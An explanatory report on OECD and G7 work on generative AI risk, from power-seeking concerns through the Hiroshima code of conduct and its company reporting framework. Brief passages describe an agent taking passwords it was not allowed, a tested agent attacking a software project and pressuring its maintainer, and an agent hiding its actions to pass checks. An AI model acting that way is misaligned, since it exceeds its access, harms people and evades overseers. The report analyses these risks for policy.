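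The usual argument about power-seeking is that more money, time or access to computers would help an AI system with almost any goal, so it might seek them even if power is not its ultimate goal. On its page about generative AI's risks, the OECD describes the danger as "hidden sub-goals" that a system pursues to achieve its main objective. For example, an AI agent told to increase a company's sales might obtain passwords it was not supposed to have because they help it reach more customers. People mainly disagree about whether training produces goals stable enough to cause such behaviour outside artificial tests. Sceptics can point out that a language model may imitate an ambitious character without having any lasting plan, although the imitation can still do damage if the model has access to real accounts.

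Collective disempowerment could happen without any power-seeking. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide on loans, and its staff gradually lose the skill to check the decisions. Competitors do the same to save money. Each bank could have reversed its choice at first, but after ten years few people may be left who can do the job.

The summary cites only "recent AI safety research" for these claims. Its language closely resembles that of Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that researchers should anticipate such harms. They say a system has more agency if it can achieve a goal without detailed instructions, affects the world directly, acts as though it is pursuing an objective, and plans over long periods. These criteria help officials decide which systems to examine, but they do not measure how often models seek power.

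The OECD illustrates the passage with an image from *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which a language model controlled 25 characters in a small town. The characters planned their days and organised a party. The experiment showed that software built around a language model can carry out plans over time. This result is relevant to agency but not to power-seeking.

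### Should language models be able to act?

The April report left open the more practical question of whether powerful models should be able to send emails or make purchases themselves. The OECD placed this question under its AI Principle on accountability and said that "guardrails may be called for" to control some models that can affect the real world.

The OECD was concerned that even developers don't fully understand how their models reach a result, so they can't reliably predict or limit what the models do. It also noted that companies were competing to release popular products. It recommended researching quality control and setting standards for each application that systems would meet throughout their development and use. For instance, a standard for an agent that pays invoices might require a spending limit and a record of every payment.

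Governments could also set minimum requirements for the AI systems they buy. This is quicker than passing a general law, since a ministry can refuse to buy a system that doesn't meet them. Suppliers may then apply the same standard to the systems they sell to other customers. But the requirements wouldn't bind companies that don't sell to governments. The OECD was also developing a monitor of AI incidents reported in the press, to provide more evidence for discussions of safety.

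Developers have since released the kind of models the April report asked about. By late 2026 AI agents are in regular commercial use, especially for writing software, and some work in large teams. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, though this measures capacity rather than use. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute described in October 2026, an agent with internet access attacked a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer, although the institute says no harm resulted. The April report's concern about models that developers can't reliably constrain is much less hypothetical after this case, though one case doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

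### The 2024 report on AI futures

The OECD returned to these long-term questions in November 2024 with *Assessing potential future AI risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. The OECD's post summarising that report, *AI's potential futures*, lists ten benefits and ten risks. The benefits and risks below are not paired by row.

| Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | More sophisticated cyberattacks |
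| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation |
| Less poverty and inequality | Races that put speed before safety |
| Progress on problems such as climate change | AI objectives that don't match human intentions |
| Better decisions and forecasts | Concentration of power |
| Better production and sharing of information | Incidents and disasters in critical systems |
| Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance |
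| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up |
| More capable citizens and civil society | Opaque systems and unclear accountability |
| More transparent and accountable institutions | Greater inequality |

The OECD later made the 2023 paper's concern about power-seeking part of a broader risk, "misaligned objectives". Its example of that risk is much more ordinary than power-seeking, an AI system that reviews job applications and learns to repeat past discrimination. It also says misalignment could have catastrophic consequences as systems become more autonomous. Grouping the two problems makes misalignment easier for officials to grasp, but they need different remedies. An agent that hides what it is doing may pass the kind of check an employer can use to look for bias in hiring decisions.

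The growth forecast also changed, from 7% to a range of 1% to 7% by 2033. That range excludes a speculative tenfold increase over several decades if developers create artificial general intelligence. The OECD says governments should give more thought to scenarios in which advanced AI displaces enough labour to fundamentally change wages and employment.

The post also lists ten policy actions, several firmer than anything in the 2023 summary. They include rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, bans on some uses, compulsory disclosure of how developers built and tested their systems, and international cooperation to stop competition from undermining safety. The OECD does not rank the ten risks by likelihood, so a government with a limited budget would still have to decide which to deal with first.

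## Consulting experts and G7 governments, and what the G7 did next

The OECD also held an online meeting of experts on generative AI on 31 May 2023, and over the summer it compiled G7 governments' answers to a questionnaire on the subject. Both exercises collected opinions and priorities rather than new measurements of the technology. The questionnaire answers informed talks that led to a code of conduct for AI developers, and companies still report to the OECD on how they follow the code.

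### The expert meeting

The meeting had three co-chairs: Francesca Rossi of IBM, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Fourteen other experts contributed, one of them only in writing. They came from universities, Meta, the OECD itself and campaign groups such as Access Now. According to a later version of the OECD's summary (2023), the participants included candidates for a new OECD expert group on the future of AI, so they were not a representative sample of the field.

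The experts spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The OECD therefore published the experts' names and views without saying who held which view. Readers can't tell whether a request for lighter rules came from a company or a professor, or how many people agreed with it.

The OECD put three questions to the group:

- How might governments control the release of powerful models, and how can anyone judge the quality of what the models produce?
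- How can governments try out new kinds of regulation in ways that benefit both countries and companies?
- How can researchers compare AI's abilities with people's, and work out what those abilities mean for jobs?

### Where the experts disagreed

On the first question, people disagreed about whether to regulate models or the products built on them. Those who favoured rules for models wanted regulators, researchers and auditors to test a model before its release. One proposal was to copy the evidence standards for digital health products, which require developers to show that a product works and that its harms are under control. Independent testing was difficult because outsiders could often send prompts to a model but not see the model itself or its training data.

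One argument for regulating products was that powerful models were already in circulation through commercial releases, leaks and open-source projects, so a check before release would come too late for them. If a government instead sets requirements for medical chatbots, for example, their makers will need models and data that meet those requirements and will demand them from suppliers. However, a small medical software firm may have little bargaining power with a large AI developer. Rules for each use can be more precise, but regulators have to write new ones whenever a new use appears. Some participants wanted to combine the two approaches.

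Contributors disagreed in their written submissions about how strict the rules should be. One view was that governments should require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and file risk evaluations, because a general-purpose model may have abilities its developers never intended. The opposing view was that "panic" about AI could lead to blanket rules and slow certification. Its supporters preferred oversight that regulators could adjust as products changed.

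Even they accepted longer testing for high-risk applications, so the gap was narrower than it looks. But a regulator can only order extra tests for a high-risk system if it already knows the system is risky, and testing may be the only way to find that out for a general-purpose model. That is a good reason to require some testing of the most capable models, whatever rules apply to other products.

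Labelling also divided the group. Supporters wanted chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and they wanted companies to label AI-generated content. One idea was to store encrypted records from AI systems so that people could trace a text or picture to its source. A sceptic pointed to customer service, where one employee may let AI write the whole reply and another may use it only for suggestions, which makes it hard to say when a reply needs a label. The objection is weaker against a rule for fully automated chatbots, which are easier to define.

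Several contributors worried about enforcement. One suggestion was to make companies delete models built with flawed data, because fines may not deter very profitable companies. The summary attributes the main difficulty to governance rather than technology, yet elsewhere it says that the necessary metrics and testing tools did not exist. Whichever was the main difficulty, regulators could not have penalised companies for failing tests that had not yet been developed.

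The group discussed regulatory experiments, including randomised trials of AI inside large companies. If companies had introduced chatbots in randomly chosen offices, researchers could now tell more easily whether AI caused the fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to it.

For the third question, participants suggested tracking wages and the tasks listed in job advertisements. According to a written contribution, companies may redesign a job to make it easier to automate. A shop assistant is hard to replace, but Amazon designed a shop in which machines could do many of the tasks and software could manage the workers who did the rest. Ratings of jobs as they exist today, such as those behind the OECD's 27% figure, can miss the effect of this kind of redesign.

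### What worried G7 governments

The OECD sent the questionnaire to G7 members. In October 2023 Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told Parliament that G7 members had worried most about disinformation and that privacy came third (transcript, openparliament.ca, 2023). In other testimony he said copyright came second and mentioned bias and discrimination after privacy. He also said the OECD had asked about benefits, including productivity.

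Dufresne described this as a survey of ministers. In their statement, the G7 (2023) digital ministers said OECD staff had drafted the report in July and August from a working group's input. They listed transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety as key concerns, without ranking them. They listed productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare, and help with the climate crisis as opportunities.

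The G7 has seven member countries, and the European Union also takes part in its meetings. If seven governments answer a question, a change in one government's answer moves the result by 14 percentage points, so a difference between second and third place could reflect a single official's judgement.

In May, the G7 leaders had already suggested topics for the talks, including copyright, transparency and disinformation, as reported in Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). The ministers confirmed that the OECD's report was based on the leaders' priorities, so it is not surprising that disinformation and copyright ranked highly. Privacy's third place is more informative because the leaders had not named it among their suggested topics.

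A survey like this is good evidence of what governments wanted to discuss, but it can't show how large a risk is. Officials may rank a problem highly because an election is coming, voters complain about it or their ministry is already drafting a law. They may also rank an unlikely disaster below problems that would do far less damage.

### The September paper's connection to the G7

The September paper came out 11 days after the G7 report and covers many of the same topics, including disinformation, intellectual property and unfair treatment. But the OECD's summary of the paper does not mention the questionnaire or the expert meeting, and the ministers' statement does not mention the paper. The OECD lists the paper and the G7 report separately on its website.

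When the OECD revised its AI Principles, it cited the September paper for a point about privacy. That point may repeat a finding from the questionnaire, where privacy was also among the main concerns. This hints at a connection, but privacy was a common concern in 2023, and the point could have come from many other places. The same organisation was also working on both texts in the same months, which could easily explain the overlap without any direct influence.

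The September summary also discusses jobs and the gradual loss of human control, which the ministers did not name among their key concerns. This fits the purposes of the two texts, since the G7 report was meant to help governments agree on priorities, while the September paper was meant to introduce a wider set of problems. There is no sign that the G7 relied on the paper.

The April report mentioned a possible "Global Challenge on Digital Trust", and in September the ministers welcomed plans for a "Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI".

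### From the questionnaire to a code of conduct

On 7 September 2023 the ministers endorsed the OECD's report and promised guiding principles, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and joint projects. They also published ten draft principles, in which they asked developers to take safety measures before releasing a system, fix weaknesses found later, report publicly on what the system can and can't do, protect it against intruders and insiders, and help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.

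The draft did not follow the questionnaire's ranking closely. It had no principle on copyright and mentioned privacy only in connection with policies developers should disclose. The ministers promised to keep considering both. The final code has eleven actions, and the eleventh is to put protections in place for personal data and intellectual property.

The G7's approach combines elements of both sides of the experts' debate. The code targets developers of advanced systems, as supporters of rules for models wanted, but it is voluntary. The ministers also let each country decide whether to apply the guiding principles through laws, voluntary commitments or both, which made agreement easier among governments with very different views on regulation.

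The ministers adopted the full package in December 2023, including the code and a broader set of principles for everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI. In March 2024 they agreed to monitor how companies applied the code and asked the OECD to work out a way to do it.

The OECD drafted a questionnaire for companies and tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including developers, start-ups, universities and auditing firms, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The final version, the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, opened on 7 February 2025. It had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects including risk assessment, watermarks and safety research. The OECD publishes the answers online.

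### What companies reported

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025 and had 25 by the end of the first round. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that took part. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 of the reports. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, but none from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, which are also G7 members. The 17 organisations on the task force had helped develop the framework, but fewer than half of them submitted a report.

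In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of 20 reports. Many organisations said they used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Some developers of very capable models had set thresholds at which a model's dangerous abilities would trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers often published documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses mostly gave this information in contracts. Watermarks and similar tools were still uncommon outside some large firms, two years after the ministers had put them in the draft principles.

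According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants also found that writing their transparency reports clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This is plausible, because a company has to find out what its teams do before it can describe it.

When it announced the analysis, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence shows only that developers say they are taking such steps. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general and hard to check. Companies often failed to separate their current practices from their plans. They described safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates.

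The questions were part of the problem. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), the form used in the pilot, asked how an organisation identifies and classifies risks. A company can answer both parts by describing a procedure, without reporting any risk it has found. Many questions in the 2025 version prompted companies to confirm that they had a policy, so the answers gave little detail about how it worked.

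The reports were also difficult to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some replaced answers with links to their own websites, which they can change at any time.

### The framework in 2026

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and it covers AI agents. Participants and outside reviewers had asked for a more structured form, and many questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. The boxes make it possible to count how many organisations report a practice, but not to verify that they follow it.

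More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which had reported in the first round, were not on the list, although companies could report without pledging. The OECD had received 31 reports by the end of September, so at least 19 of the organisations that pledged had not yet submitted one. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will contribute to its next analysis.

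Answers to the new questions, reported in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, show that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 have specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. Assessing the whole system matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it has access to a company's payment system.

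### Criticism of the code and the case for it

The main criticism is that nobody has to follow the code or report on it, and nobody checks what companies report about themselves. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Unmitigated?*, which examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample excludes unlisted developers, and a company may manage a risk without discussing it in public. Still, the results suggest that companies will often leave out important risks when they can choose which ones to discuss.

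*The Gender Code* (2025) criticises the guiding principles and the code for not mentioning gender, and the code for not explicitly calling for diversity in the teams that develop AI. The paper accepts that general commitments, such as identifying and reducing risks, can cover harm to women. However, a company could appear to meet such a commitment by describing its tests for bias in general, without saying whether it had compared results for women and men. The OECD could fix much of this without changing the code by adding a direct question about which groups a company compares.

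The case for a voluntary format is that it can reach companies and countries that no single law covers. A common set of questions also saves work for companies that operate in several countries. Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern subjects covered by the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. Of those, 58% match the EU requirements at least partly, or a little under half of all the questions. The overlap is useful because the OECD's reports are public, while much of what companies prepare under the EU rules goes to regulators.

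Voluntary reporting can also lead to mandatory reporting. Saeri and colleagues compare it to climate reporting, which began with companies publishing figures in inconsistent formats. A task force recommended a common format in 2017, and regulators later based mandatory standards on it. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar European firms. But that effect came from a legal requirement, and emissions are easier to measure than the quality of a company's risk management.

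Participants in the first round strongly opposed any ranking of their reports, arguing that it would penalise honest companies. A company that admits to a failed safety test could indeed look worse than one that never ran the test. But if customers and governments can't tell good practice from bad, careful companies gain little by reporting. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, when the audit took place and what it found. This would reward companies for providing evidence without ranking them. Governments could encourage it by favouring companies with audited reports when they buy AI systems.
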